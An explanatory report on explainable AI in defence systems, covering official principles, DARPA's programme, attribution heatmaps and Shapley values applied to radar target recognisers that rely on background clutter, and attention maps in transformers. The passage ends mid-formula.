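# Explainable AI in mission-critical defence systems: attention maps, counterfactual explanations and model audits

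## What an explanation of a military AI system is meant to do

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of AI research that tries to explain why a model produced a given output. A model here is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules somebody wrote down. Armed forces have an interest in such explanations because they use models in work where a wrong output can kill the wrong people. Researchers have proposed many explanation methods, which are procedures for explaining a particular output of a model. Some produce a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image according to how much each contributed to the output. Others give a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the input that would have changed the output. A model audit is a larger undertaking, in which people other than the developers examine a model, its data and its records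 against stated requirements.

### Three kinds of defence system

The US Department of Defense had counted 378 uses of AI across its organisation by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three kinds of system come up repeatedly in research on explanation.

Target recognisers take an image and return labels with scores. Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and flags unusual activity for analysts in near real time. Other recognisers work on radar images, which a computer builds from echoes gathered along a flight path. Radar works through cloud and in darkness, but its images are patterns of bright points and shadows that an untrained person finds hard to check by eye, so a wrong label is easier to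 miss.

Engineers usually use reinforcement learning to train agents that steer vehicles or aircraft. The agent tries actions, mostly in simulation, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. The result is a policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into the next action. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective research teams, proposed a simulated drone as a test case and asked for explanations of its high-level decisions, but not of its low-level motor control. An agent's reasons are hard to show in a picture because the benefit of a turn may come only several moves later.

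Decision-support systems offer options or recommendations to a person, who makes the decision. The newest ones use language models, which are networks trained on huge quantities of text to continue a passage and then adapted to answer questions. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, announced in its January 2026 strategy a project to build AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another project, GenAI.mil, is to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, name Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, among those planned for classified networks. The strategy also calls for new models to be in service within 30 days of their public release, so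 what staff have learned about how one model behaves may not hold for its successor.

### How a network learns, and why its reasons are hard to read

Most systems of all these kinds use a neural network, which is essentially a very long formula. An image enters as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation such as setting negative sums to zero, and passes the results on. The last layer gives each label a score, such as 0.93 for "tank" and 0.04 for "truck".

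The weights start out random. In training, a program feeds in an image whose label is known and computes an error, L, which is large when the correct label gets a low score. For every weight w, it computes the slope ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the error changes as w increases, and then replaces w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. After millions of these steps, the formula usually gives the right label. To test it, engineers run the formula on labelled images kept out of training and count the correct answers.

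This procedure does not require the numbers in the middle layers to correspond to anything a person has a name for. An engineer with white-box access, which means access to the internal weights and activity, can print every weight and still lack an explanation of the output, because a concept such as "gun barrel" (if the network has one at all) is spread over thousands of them. An operator usually has less information and, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, can see inputs and outputs but not the inner workings. Older AI systems used explicit logic and could print the steps they had taken. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that even those traces fell short of what users needed, and that the systems broke down on real-world complexity.

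Training also favours any pattern that lowers the error, even one unrelated to the object. Suppose an army photographs its tanks on a grassy exercise ground and its trucks in a paved depot. Grass then predicts "tank" as well as a turret does, and the network may learn to rely on the grass. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the collected data but is unrelated to it outside that data. The usual test will not expose it if the held-back images come from the same exercise ground and depot.

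A model's reliance on grass becomes apparent when the army moves to a desert. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a model and those in which soldiers use it. Armed forces can hardly avoid it, because they collect data in exercises and past wars, then fight elsewhere against people who are trying to change their appearance. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2021) warns that autonomous systems will not always perform in use as they did in testing, and that some failures will be both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. An explanation that exposed the reliance on grass beforehand would let engineers correct it before it caused a failure in use.

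### Faithful and plausible explanations

The explanation would have to be correct, though. The same network might label a new photograph "tank" because of the grass, while the heatmap supplied with the label shows a red patch exactly on the tank and satisfies the analyst. Such a heatmap is plausible, since people find it convincing, but it is not faithful, since it does not match what the model computed. This can happen because an explanation method performs its own calculation on the network, which may pick out sharp edges and compact objects whatever the network relied on. Altering the picture can reveal the mismatch. If the score for "tank" collapses when somebody paints sand over the grass, but hardly moves when somebody removes the tank and leaves the grass, the heatmap is not faithful.

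A heatmap that highlighted the grass would have been the useful one, even though it would have looked like a malfunction. People's approval of an explanation is therefore evidence that it is plausible, but little evidence that it is accurate. Plausibility and accuracy are easy to confuse, even in technical work. MIT Lincoln Laboratory holds that operators will fully trust AI systems only if explanations fit human perception and expectations, and adds that current techniques tend to be untrustworthy. Fitting explanations to expectations does not make them more trustworthy and could make the problem worse, because an analyst will not question a false explanation that matches what they already believe.

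Marijan (2025) raises a related doubt about surrogate models in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of transparency in military AI. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that researchers fit to the outputs of a complicated one to get something readable. It can agree with the original on most cases and still reach its answers differently. Marijan borrows the phrase "ersatz understanding" for what a reader gets from much of this research.

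### Predictability, reliability and models that people can read directly

Writers on military AI use "explainable" alongside several related terms, not always consistently. In the UNIDIR study *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes predictability from understandability. A predictable system does what people expect, and an understandable one does so for reasons people can understand. An operator may know from long practice that a certain drone always climbs when it loses its radio link, without knowing why. Knowing why would help mainly in situations that the operator's practice did not cover.

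Reliability is how often a system performs correctly under stated conditions. Engineers can measure it without any explanation, by running enough trials. If a recogniser is right in 990 of 1,000 trials, that is valuable evidence of how well it works in similar conditions, but it may still reach its answers for bad reasons. An explanation can also be perfectly faithful to a model that is usually wrong.

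Some models need no explanation method because people can read them directly, such as a decision tree with six branches or a short list of if-then rules. This report calls that property interpretability, although usage varies. Marijan, for instance, uses the word for operators' understanding of how a model works and why it decides as it does. The traditional objection to readable models is that they perform worse. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph, which they call notional, where deep networks score highest on performance and lowest on explainability, while decision trees do the reverse. The graph depicts an assumption that was common when the research began, and it does not establish that a given military task needs an opaque model.

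### Who asks for an explanation, and what for

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* observes that there is no reusable definition of what makes an autonomous system explainable, and that designers have to find out the needs of each group of users, which differ a good deal.

Developers want explanations to help them find faults and improve the model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists debugging, choosing input features and improving training data among their purposes. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), gives the example of Guided Zoom, which compares the evidence behind a network's first answer with the evidence the network relied on in training, and corrects the answer where they disagree. On a collection of aircraft images, it raised accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9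 per cent. The gain is small, but it can be measured without relying on whether anyone finds the explanation persuasive.

Before a model reaches the field, a tester wants to know where it will fail and whether anyone has tampered with it. One form of tampering is a backdoor, in which an attacker corrupts the training so that the model errs whenever a chosen trigger, such as a coloured patch, appears in the image. Turek reports that in September 2020 a person with an explanation tool was better at finding backdoored models than the automated detectors of the time were on their own.

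Operators have less time and no interest in the network itself. Gunning's 2016 briefing listed their needs as questions, including why the system did this and not something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, and how to correct an error. Asking why the system did not do something else is a request for a counterfactual explanation. An operator reading a long, detailed explanation may decide too late, a danger that the *Abstract Architecture* paper also points out.

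A commander is responsible for the decision to use a system, and so needs to understand its overall limits more than the reasons behind one output. Article 36, a group that campaigns for restrictions on weapons, argues that a commander must know what will fall within a weapon's target profile, including objects that nobody means to hit, but need not be a programmer to know it. Legal reviewers have the harder task of judging whether a system can be used in line with the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) lists ten legal questions, the first of which is whether a process with an unexplainable outcome can count as discriminating at all. A heatmap for one photograph could not answer that question, because the reviewer needs to know how the system tells targets from other things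 across the conditions in which soldiers will use it.

The last people to need an explanation are investigators, after a strike on the wrong building or the loss of an aircraft. They need the input, the model version, the output that the operator saw and a faithful explanation. Turek's slides list after-action reviews among the occasions for explanation, and also say that explanations help service members justify actions and decisions. These two purposes can conflict, because a plausible explanation is enough to justify a decision but will lead an inquiry to the wrong cause if it is unfaithful.

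### What the United States and NATO ask for

Official principles set only general requirements for explaining military AI. In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that it be "traceable". *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* defines this as requiring that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle called "Explainability and Traceability", which requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent, including through the use of review methodologies, sources, and procedures", backed by verification and validation at NATO or national level. Both texts list reliability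 as a separate principle.

Neither wording requires a reason for each output. A programme could satisfy the American one with good records and trained staff even if the network itself stayed opaque, and neither defines "appropriate" or specifies who decides. NATO kept its six principles when it revised the strategy. The American principle is less settled. The deputy secretary reaffirmed it in May 2021, but the January 2026 strategy does not mention traceability. Under the heading of responsible AI, that strategy refers to models free from ideological tuning and from usage limits beyond the law, and it orders that existing AI policy be brought into line. Compliance is also uneven. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of ten projects told GAO that their requirements did not align with the department's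 responsible-AI tenets.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The largest military effort to supply the missing techniques came before either set of principles. DARPA drew up its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The programme aimed for systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Under that definition, one purpose of explanation is to help the user predict what the system will do. The intended users were intelligence analysts deciding which of a system's recommendations to pursue, and operators deciding which missions to give to an autonomous vehicle.

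Gunning and Aha describe three technical strategies:

- Deep explanation alters a deep network or its training so that it learns features people can recognise, or adds a component that generates explanations. One proposal was to train a second network, much like those that write captions for photographs, to produce explanations without identifying the features that the first network had used. It is easy to see how such a network could become fluent and plausible with no guarantee of being faithful.
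- Interpretable models replace the opaque network with something more structured, for example an ordered list of rules with probabilities attached.
- Model induction treats any model as a black box, varies the inputs, records the outputs, and infers a simpler model that behaves in much the same way. Researchers can apply it to a sealed commercial product, provided that they can query it, but what they get is an approximation.

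Eleven teams built systems along these lines. A twelfth, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory served as evaluator. In the planned experiments, people would do a task with full explanations, with partial ones and with none, and also with a conventional system as a control. DARPA proposed to measure user satisfaction, the accuracy of the user's mental model of the system, task performance, appropriate trust and, as an extra, the user's ability to correct errors. It did not list faithfulness, and the closest measure was how well users could predict what the system would do next. A misleading explanation ought to make that harder, but users can also predict well from experience alone. DARPA deliberately judged explanations by their benefit to users, and the programme tested for that benefit in user studies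 with some 12,700 participants.

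## Attribution heatmaps, and what they found in radar target recognisers

Each colour in a heatmap represents an attribution, a number that measures how much that part of the input contributed to the output. Some methods measure contribution by how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, and others by how much it falls when a whole region is removed. Two correct programs can therefore produce different heatmaps for the same model and photograph.

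### Gradients and Grad-CAM

Training relies on the gradient, or slope, of the error with respect to each weight. The same calculation can give the gradient of a label's score y with respect to each pixel, ∂y/∂xᵢ, which is large where a slight change in brightness would change the score a lot. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) was an early demonstration of heatmaps made from these gradients.

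A slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the actual image, and this can mislead. Suppose the score for "tank" rises by 1 as the brightness of a turret goes from 0 to 1, and then levels off. In a photograph where the brightness is 3, the slope is zero and so is the turret's attribution, even though the score would lose that whole point if the turret went dark. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids this problem (called saturation) by starting from a reference image, the baseline, which is often plain black. It moves from the baseline b to the real image x in small steps, averages the slopes along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel:

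attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂y/∂xᵢ between b and x

In the turret example, the slope is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 after that, so it averages 1/3. Multiplying this average by the change in brightness, 3, gives the turret its full point.

Grad-CAM is the gradient method that recurs most often in work on military images. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last set of these maps and computes the slope of the label's score with respect to every cell. Averaging the slopes over map k gives that map a weight, αₖ. The program then adds up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, sets negative totals to zero, and stretches the result over the image:

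heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

If a map that responds to tracks has weight 2 and one that responds to foliage has weight −1, a cell where their values are 3 and 1 gets 2×3 − 1×1 = 5. A cell where their values are 0 and 4 gets −4 and stays blank. Selvaraju and colleagues discarded the negative cells because they probably belong to other labels.

The grid in their networks had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. A vehicle photographed from the air may occupy only a few cells. For this reason, *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of animal detection in aerial images, used two variants that skip the averaging and combine slopes and map values cell by cell. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) also found Grad-CAM maps of radar classifiers incomplete and short of detail, and proposed a method that draws finer ones. Finer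 maps are easier to read but not necessarily more faithful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods for malaria diagnosis, points out that Grad-CAM is also prone to saturation.

### LIME, a simple substitute around one image

Gradients require white-box access. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only the ability to query the model. The program cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the model's score for each altered image. It then looks for a weighted sum that reproduces those scores, by choosing the weights w that minimise

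Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w·z)²

Here z is a list with a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each grey one, f(z) is the model's score, and π(z) is a factor that shrinks as the altered image gets further from the original. The weights are the attributions. For the photograph of a tank on grass, they might be 0.50 for the turret and 0.35 for the grass, which would give an engineer good reason to recheck the training images.

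Ribeiro and colleagues found this sort of fault in a text classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier labelled 94 per cent of held-back posts correctly, but LIME gave high weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

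The weighted sum is the kind of surrogate Marijan distrusts, though it has to match the model only near one image. It may fail even there, because a sum cannot express that the turret matters only when the gun barrel is also visible. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation of this form may not exist if the model is complicated enough near that image. They recommend measuring how well the sum fits and showing the user that figure.

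### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. In attribution, the players are parts of the input and the winnings are the score. A radar image of a vehicle has three obvious parts, which are the target itself, the clutter (echoes from the ground around it) and the shadow, the dark area behind the vehicle that the radar beam does not reach. Let v(S) be the score when only the regions in the set S are visible, and n the number of regions. The Shapley value of region i is

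φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of regions without i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of all orderings of the regions in which the members of S come first, followed immediately by i. The second bracket is the change in the score when i is added to S.

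In an invented example, the target alone scores 4, clutter alone 3, shadow alone 1, target and clutter 9, target and shadow 6, clutter and shadow 5, all three 12, and none 0. With three regions, the weight is 1/3 when a region joins nothing, 1/6 when it joins one particular region, and 1/3 when it joins both of the others.

| Region | Added to nothing (1/3) | Added to one region (1/6 each) | Added to both others (1/3) | Shapley value |
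|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4 − 0 = 4 | clutter: 9 − 3 = 6; shadow: 6 − 1 = 5 | 12 − 5 = 7 | 5.5 |
| Clutter | 3 − 0 = 3 | target: 9 − 4 = 5; shadow: 5 − 1 = 4 | 12 − 6 = 6 | 4.5 |
| Shadow | 1 − 0 = 1 | target: 6 − 4 = 2; clutter: 5 − 3 = 2 | 12 − 9 = 3 | 2.0 |

For the target this is 4/3 + 6/6 + 5/6 + 7/3 = 5.5. The three values add up to 12, the score of the whole image, and clutter accounts for 37.5 per cent of it.

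Clutter scored 3 alone, but its Shapley value is 4.5 because it also gets a share of two bonuses. Target and clutter together score 9, which is 2 more than the sum of their separate scores, and the Shapley rule splits that bonus equally, so clutter gets 1. It gets another 0.5 from a similar bonus with the shadow. A high value for clutter can therefore mean that the model recognises vehicles by the ground, that the ground strengthens the evidence from the vehicle, or both.

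*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists four properties that make this rule attractive. The values add up to the total, a region that never changes the score gets zero, regions with identical effects get identical values, and if a score is the sum of two others, each region's value is the sum of its values for those two. No other rule has all four. However, the number of combinations grows from 8 for three regions to over a million for twenty, so programs that give a Shapley value to every pixel have to estimate it from samples.

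### Eight recognisers and the ground around the vehicles

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, made this calculation for MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released in the 1990s. (SAR is synthetic aperture radar, the imaging radar described earlier, and ATR is automatic target recognition.) *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes MSTAR as a key academic benchmark of the past three decades. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on it.

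In 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and colleagues warned that recognisers were scoring well by exploiting clutter common to the training and test images (recounted in Shaya, 2026, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*). In 2018 Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. Their heatmaps showed which parts of an image the network relied on, and Li and colleagues wanted to know how much each part contributed.

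Li and colleagues trained eight networks, three designed for radar and five from ordinary computer vision. They divided each image into target, clutter and shadow, using existing outlines derived from 3D models of the vehicles. They then replaced every combination of these regions with faint random noise, recorded the score of the correct label each time, and applied the Shapley formula. In a further experiment, they equalised the brightness of the clutter. The figures below are percentages.

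| Model | Clutter share | Target share | Shadow share | Test accuracy | Clutter share, equalised | Test accuracy, equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 35.91 | 44.52 | 19.57 | 95.70 | 6.56 | 90.30 |
| AM-CNN | 27.08 | 53.23 | 19.69 | 97.17 | 11.23 | 90.50 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31.03 | 40.79 | 28.18 | 92.83 | 24.17 | 77.56 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 33.29 | 38.16 | 28.55 | 93.06 | 23.91 | 83.12 |
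| MVGGNet | 34.21 | 33.02 | 32.77 | 95.83 | 22.52 | 90.82 |
| ResNet34 | 39.39 | 34.53 | 26.08 | 95.81 | 36.85 | 86.51 |
| ResNet50 | 37.80 | 36.46 | 25.74 | 98.00 | 36.31 | 93.29 |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 49.69 | 27.35 | 22.96 | 98.19 | 45.32 | 95.20 |

Clutter received between 27 and 50 per cent of the credit, and in four of the eight models it received more than the vehicle did. Choosing a recogniser by test accuracy would have meant picking ConvNeXtTiny, the model that relied most on clutter (49.69 per cent of the credit, against 27.35 for the vehicle). In A-ConvNet, four vehicles received negative credit, meaning that hiding them raised the correct label's score on average. These were the four whose surroundings were brightest relative to the vehicle.

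Test accuracy could not reveal any of this because the test images have the same clutter. The aircraft photographed similar flat grassland for both sets, at depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down) only two degrees apart. The ground around each type of vehicle also has its own typical brightness. In the training images, the BTR-70, an armoured personnel carrier, is about 2.9 times as bright as the ground around it (9.32 decibels), while the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun is about 6.9 times as bright (16.74 decibels). The test images have similar ratios, at 9.42 and 17.34 decibels. A network that learned to tell the two vehicles apart by the brightness of the grass would still be right on the test images.

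To test whether brightness was the cue, Li and colleagues brightened or darkened the clutter in each image so that the ratio between vehicle and ground was a random value between 11 and 14 decibels, regardless of the vehicle. A-ConvNet's clutter share dropped from 35.91 to 6.56 per cent, so brightness accounted for most of its reliance on the ground. ConvNeXtTiny's fell only from 49.69 to 45.32 per cent. Changing the overall brightness leaves the clutter's texture intact, and Li and colleagues conclude that networks with more adjustable weights can memorise the texture as well. The trend in the table supports this, but the larger networks differ in more than size, because they also started from weights trained on ordinary photographs. Test accuracy fell for every model, which Li and colleagues attribute to the new mismatch between training and test clutter.

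The shortcut has proved harder to remove than to find. A follow-up from the same group, *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023), reports that cropping the images tightly reduces the influence of clutter but does not eliminate it. Two existing methods for adapting recognisers to new conditions still had clutter shares of 26 and 34 per cent. The group's own network, HDANet, learns to outline the vehicle as well as identify it, and relied very little on clutter. *IRASNet* (2024) also used Shapley-based values to check a training method that suppresses clutter inside the network, and found that attribution shifted towards the target and its shadow.

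An enemy who can tamper with training data could deliberately plant a shortcut of this kind. In *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026), the researchers altered the background of MSTAR training images according to vehicle type, in one case by changing a single pixel so that it blended into the clutter. Measurements inside the trained model revealed the tampering. Where the planted pattern was strong, the model relied heavily on it and became much less accurate on clean images.

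### What it means to remove a region

A program cannot delete a region from an image, because the network needs a number for every pixel. It has to fill the region with substitute values, called a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects every Shapley value. A radar shadow is almost black, so painting regions black to hide them leaves the shadow in place. In the invented example, the target alone then scores 6, which was previously the score for target and shadow together. Clutter alone scores 5, target and clutter together score 12, and an entirely black image scores 1. The Shapley values become 6 for the target, 5 for the clutter and 0 for the shadow. Clutter's share rises from 37.5 to about 45 per cent, although the model and the image are the same.

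Li and colleagues chose noise because it differs from all three regions. The models still gave a nonzero score to an image made entirely of noise, and the total to be divided among the regions varied with the model, the vehicle and the baseline. Li and colleagues therefore report shares rather than raw values. Their percentages are best read as rough comparisons between models under one baseline.

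Other methods have the same difficulty. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), switching integrated gradients from a black baseline to an average one can reverse, for most features, whether the feature appears to raise or lower the score. Because each baseline answers a different question, the paper does not treat this disagreement as an error. It criticises researchers who do not state their baseline, or who present an attribution as definitive when it depends on such a choice. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) is more sceptical of fixed baselines, at least for tabular data, which rarely has a neutral reference point. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes one alternative, which is to replace the hidden features with values drawn from other examples and average the results. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the baseline can even change which attribution method performs best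 in a test. An armed force comparing two suppliers' figures for reliance on background would need to know that both had hidden the background in the same way.

A vehicle surrounded by noise is unlike anything in the training set, so a fall in the score may partly reflect how unfamiliar the image is. Shaya avoids this problem by training a fresh network on each kind of masked image and testing it on images masked in the same way. With the central 96 by 96 pixels of each MSTAR image blanked out, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, a modern network still identified the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. A network trained on the central part alone reached 98.5 per cent. The vehicle is enough for a high score, but a network can classify most images correctly without it. However, this experiment measures how much information the ground contains, and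 a network trained on whole images might not use it.

### Newer radar datasets and models

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. A drone-mounted radar imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil, and the vehicles are not centred in the images. The best network reaches 96.4 per cent accuracy when training and test images come from the same mixture of scenes. Its accuracy falls to 19.5 per cent when it is trained on sandstone and bare soil and tested on the cluttered city, factory and woodland scenes. HDANet had the highest accuracy in that test among networks that use ordinary radar images, at 33.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues suspected interference from the background.

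Shaya tested that suspicion and found that the background problem has persisted. With the vehicles blanked out, a network still identified 63.3 per cent of them in the mixed-scene test, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. In the new scenes, a network trained on whole images scored 22.8 per cent, while one trained on the vehicle and its immediate surroundings scored 30.8 per cent. The extra ground made recognition worse, so the network trained on whole images had not ignored it.

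The background explains only part of the collapse. When Shaya kept only a square 80 pixels wide around each vehicle, accuracy still fell from 94.7 per cent in the training scenes to 30.8 per cent in the new ones. Some ground remained in those squares, because the vehicles' outlines are typically 45 pixels wide. The vehicles also look different in the new scenes, because buildings hide parts of them and nearby trees add echoes. A heatmap that lay exactly on the vehicle would therefore not have guaranteed good performance there.

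Shaya found that SARATR-X, a foundation model pretrained on radar images, extracted more from the background than a network pretrained on photographs did, by 5.9 percentage points on MSTAR and 4.2 on ATRNet-STAR. The two performed almost equally on complete images. A foundation model learns general features from a large collection, in this case about 180,000 radar images, before engineers adapt it to a particular task. SARATR-X learned by filling in hidden patches of those images, and Shaya suggests, but did not test, that this teaches a model a great deal about terrain. The result comes from a single-author preprint covering one foundation model and one training recipe, but it held in all three repetitions on both datasets.

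### Infrared, video and casualty images

There is less research on other military sensors, and much of it presents example heatmaps rather than measurements. *ATRACT* (2026) describes a robotic system that helps medics assess casualties from a distance by recognising what an injured person is doing. Grad-CAM maps for head injuries centred on a hand raised to the head, which makes sense, but for arm injuries the network partly relied on background artefacts. The maps gave the developers something specific to investigate, but they do not show how often the background determined the network's answer.

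For video, an explanation also has to show when something mattered. *Real-Time Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, from the British and American defence research alliance DAIS, presents a technique that separates evidence in motion from evidence in a still frame and runs live on a small processor near the sensor. In footage of an explosion, it marked the origin of the blast and the leading edge of the debris as the relevant movement. DAIS rates the technique at readiness level 3 to 4 out of 9, so it is still at the laboratory stage.

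The recent evidence on infrared concerns language models that accept images. *Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (2026) found that the models justified many of their correct answers by citing shape or headlight reflections instead of temperature differences. These justifications are written reasons, not attributions, so they do not establish what the models relied on. A doctoral project at Tilburg University, *From transparency to trust* (2026), aims to develop an explanation method for analysing how much detectors that combine infrared and colour cameras depend on each camera as conditions change. It has not yet reported results.

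## Attention maps: what they show and whether they explain

The heatmaps in the radar studies came from calculations that researchers ran on a network after training it. A transformer, the type of network behind language models and many recent image models, computes attention weights while it processes an image. These weights set how strongly each step draws on each part of the image, and a program can colour the image by them to produce an attention map. Because the weights are part of the model's own calculation, the map appears to explain the model's output more directly than the heatmaps do. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention maps should be treated as explanations.

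### How attention works

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches. A common design cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The model turns each patch into a token, a vector (list of numbers) that encodes the patch's content and position. In a language model, tokens stand for words or parts of words. Many vision transformers add a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch, and compute the image's label from that token's final state.

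In each layer, the model multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much weight each token gives the others, and values hold the information being weighted. To update the class token, the model multiplies that token's query by each patch's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It divides each total by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, because long vectors would otherwise produce totals so large that one patch took almost all the weight. The softmax function then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each result and divides each of these powers by their sum, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1.

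Suppose an image has only two patches and each key has 64 entries. The class token's query gives a total of 11.1 with patch A and 0 with patch B. Dividing by 8 leaves about 1.39 and 0, the exponentials are about 4 and 1, and the attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The class token therefore receives 0.8 times A's value plus 0.2 times B's. Writing the queries, keys and values of all tokens as the rows of three matrices gives the formula that Vaswani and colleagues introduced with the transformer in 2017:

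softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Each layer does this several times in parallel, in separate heads that have their own matrices and can link different tokens. The layer adds the heads' combined output to each token's existing vector, a step called the residual connection, and then puts every token through a small network. A common model has 12 layers of 12 heads each. With 196 patches and a class token, it computes more than 5.5 million attention weights for one image.

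### From weights to a picture

An attention map has to discard nearly all of those numbers. The usual method takes the last layer, averages its heads, and shows the weight that the class token gives to each patch. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) follows this method, but averages over all the tokens for designs without a class token.

Maps from neighbouring layers can differ considerably. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) measured how well maps from three late layers located the objects in 2,000 photographs. Between layers 9 and 11, accuracy fell from 64.1 to 51.6 per cent for the model DeiT-B but rose from 58.2 to 68.9 per cent for CLIP-B.

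A map of the last layer also ignores everything that happened earlier. By then each patch's vector contains information from other patches, so a high weight on patch B may mean that the class token is collecting something that B took from A. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tries to trace the information back to the original input. In each layer it averages the heads into a matrix W and gives half the weight to the residual connection, which carries each token's own vector forward:

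A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Here I is the identity matrix, which links every token only to itself. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers adds up the routes from the class token back to each patch.

In an example model with two layers and two patches, A and B, the class token in the last layer gives A a weight of 0.2 and B a weight of 0.8. In the first layer, B gives 0.9 to A and 0.1 to itself, A attends only to itself, and the class token gives each patch 0.5. Rollout halves these weights and assigns the other half to each token's own earlier state. Three routes then lead back to A: through the class token's earlier state (0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125), through A (0.1 × 1 = 0.1) and through B (0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18). A's total is 0.405 and B's is 0.345. A map of the last layer would make B four times as bright as A, but rollout makes A brighter.

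Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, ranked the words by how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared this ranking with the attention weights. In the last layer, the average correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The improvement depended on the model. When they used gradients for the comparison instead, rollout's correlation was 0.54 in the small model but only 0.13 in DistilBERT, a larger language model adapted to judge whether a text is positive or negative. Raw attention in DistilBERT reached 0.09.

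Rollout ignores the value vectors and the small feed-forward network in each layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as an approximation of how information spreads, not as a record of what happens to the tokens' vectors. Rollout also ignores the label, so the maps for "tank" and "truck" are identical for the same image and model.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf addressed this in 2021 by bringing in gradients. Their method combines the gradient for a chosen label with layer-wise relevance propagation, according to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026). That technique passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Fernando, Ginige and colleagues (2026), in *CanopyFormer*, use a simpler version that needs only the attention weights and their gradients:

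Ā = average over heads of max(0, A × ∂s/∂A)

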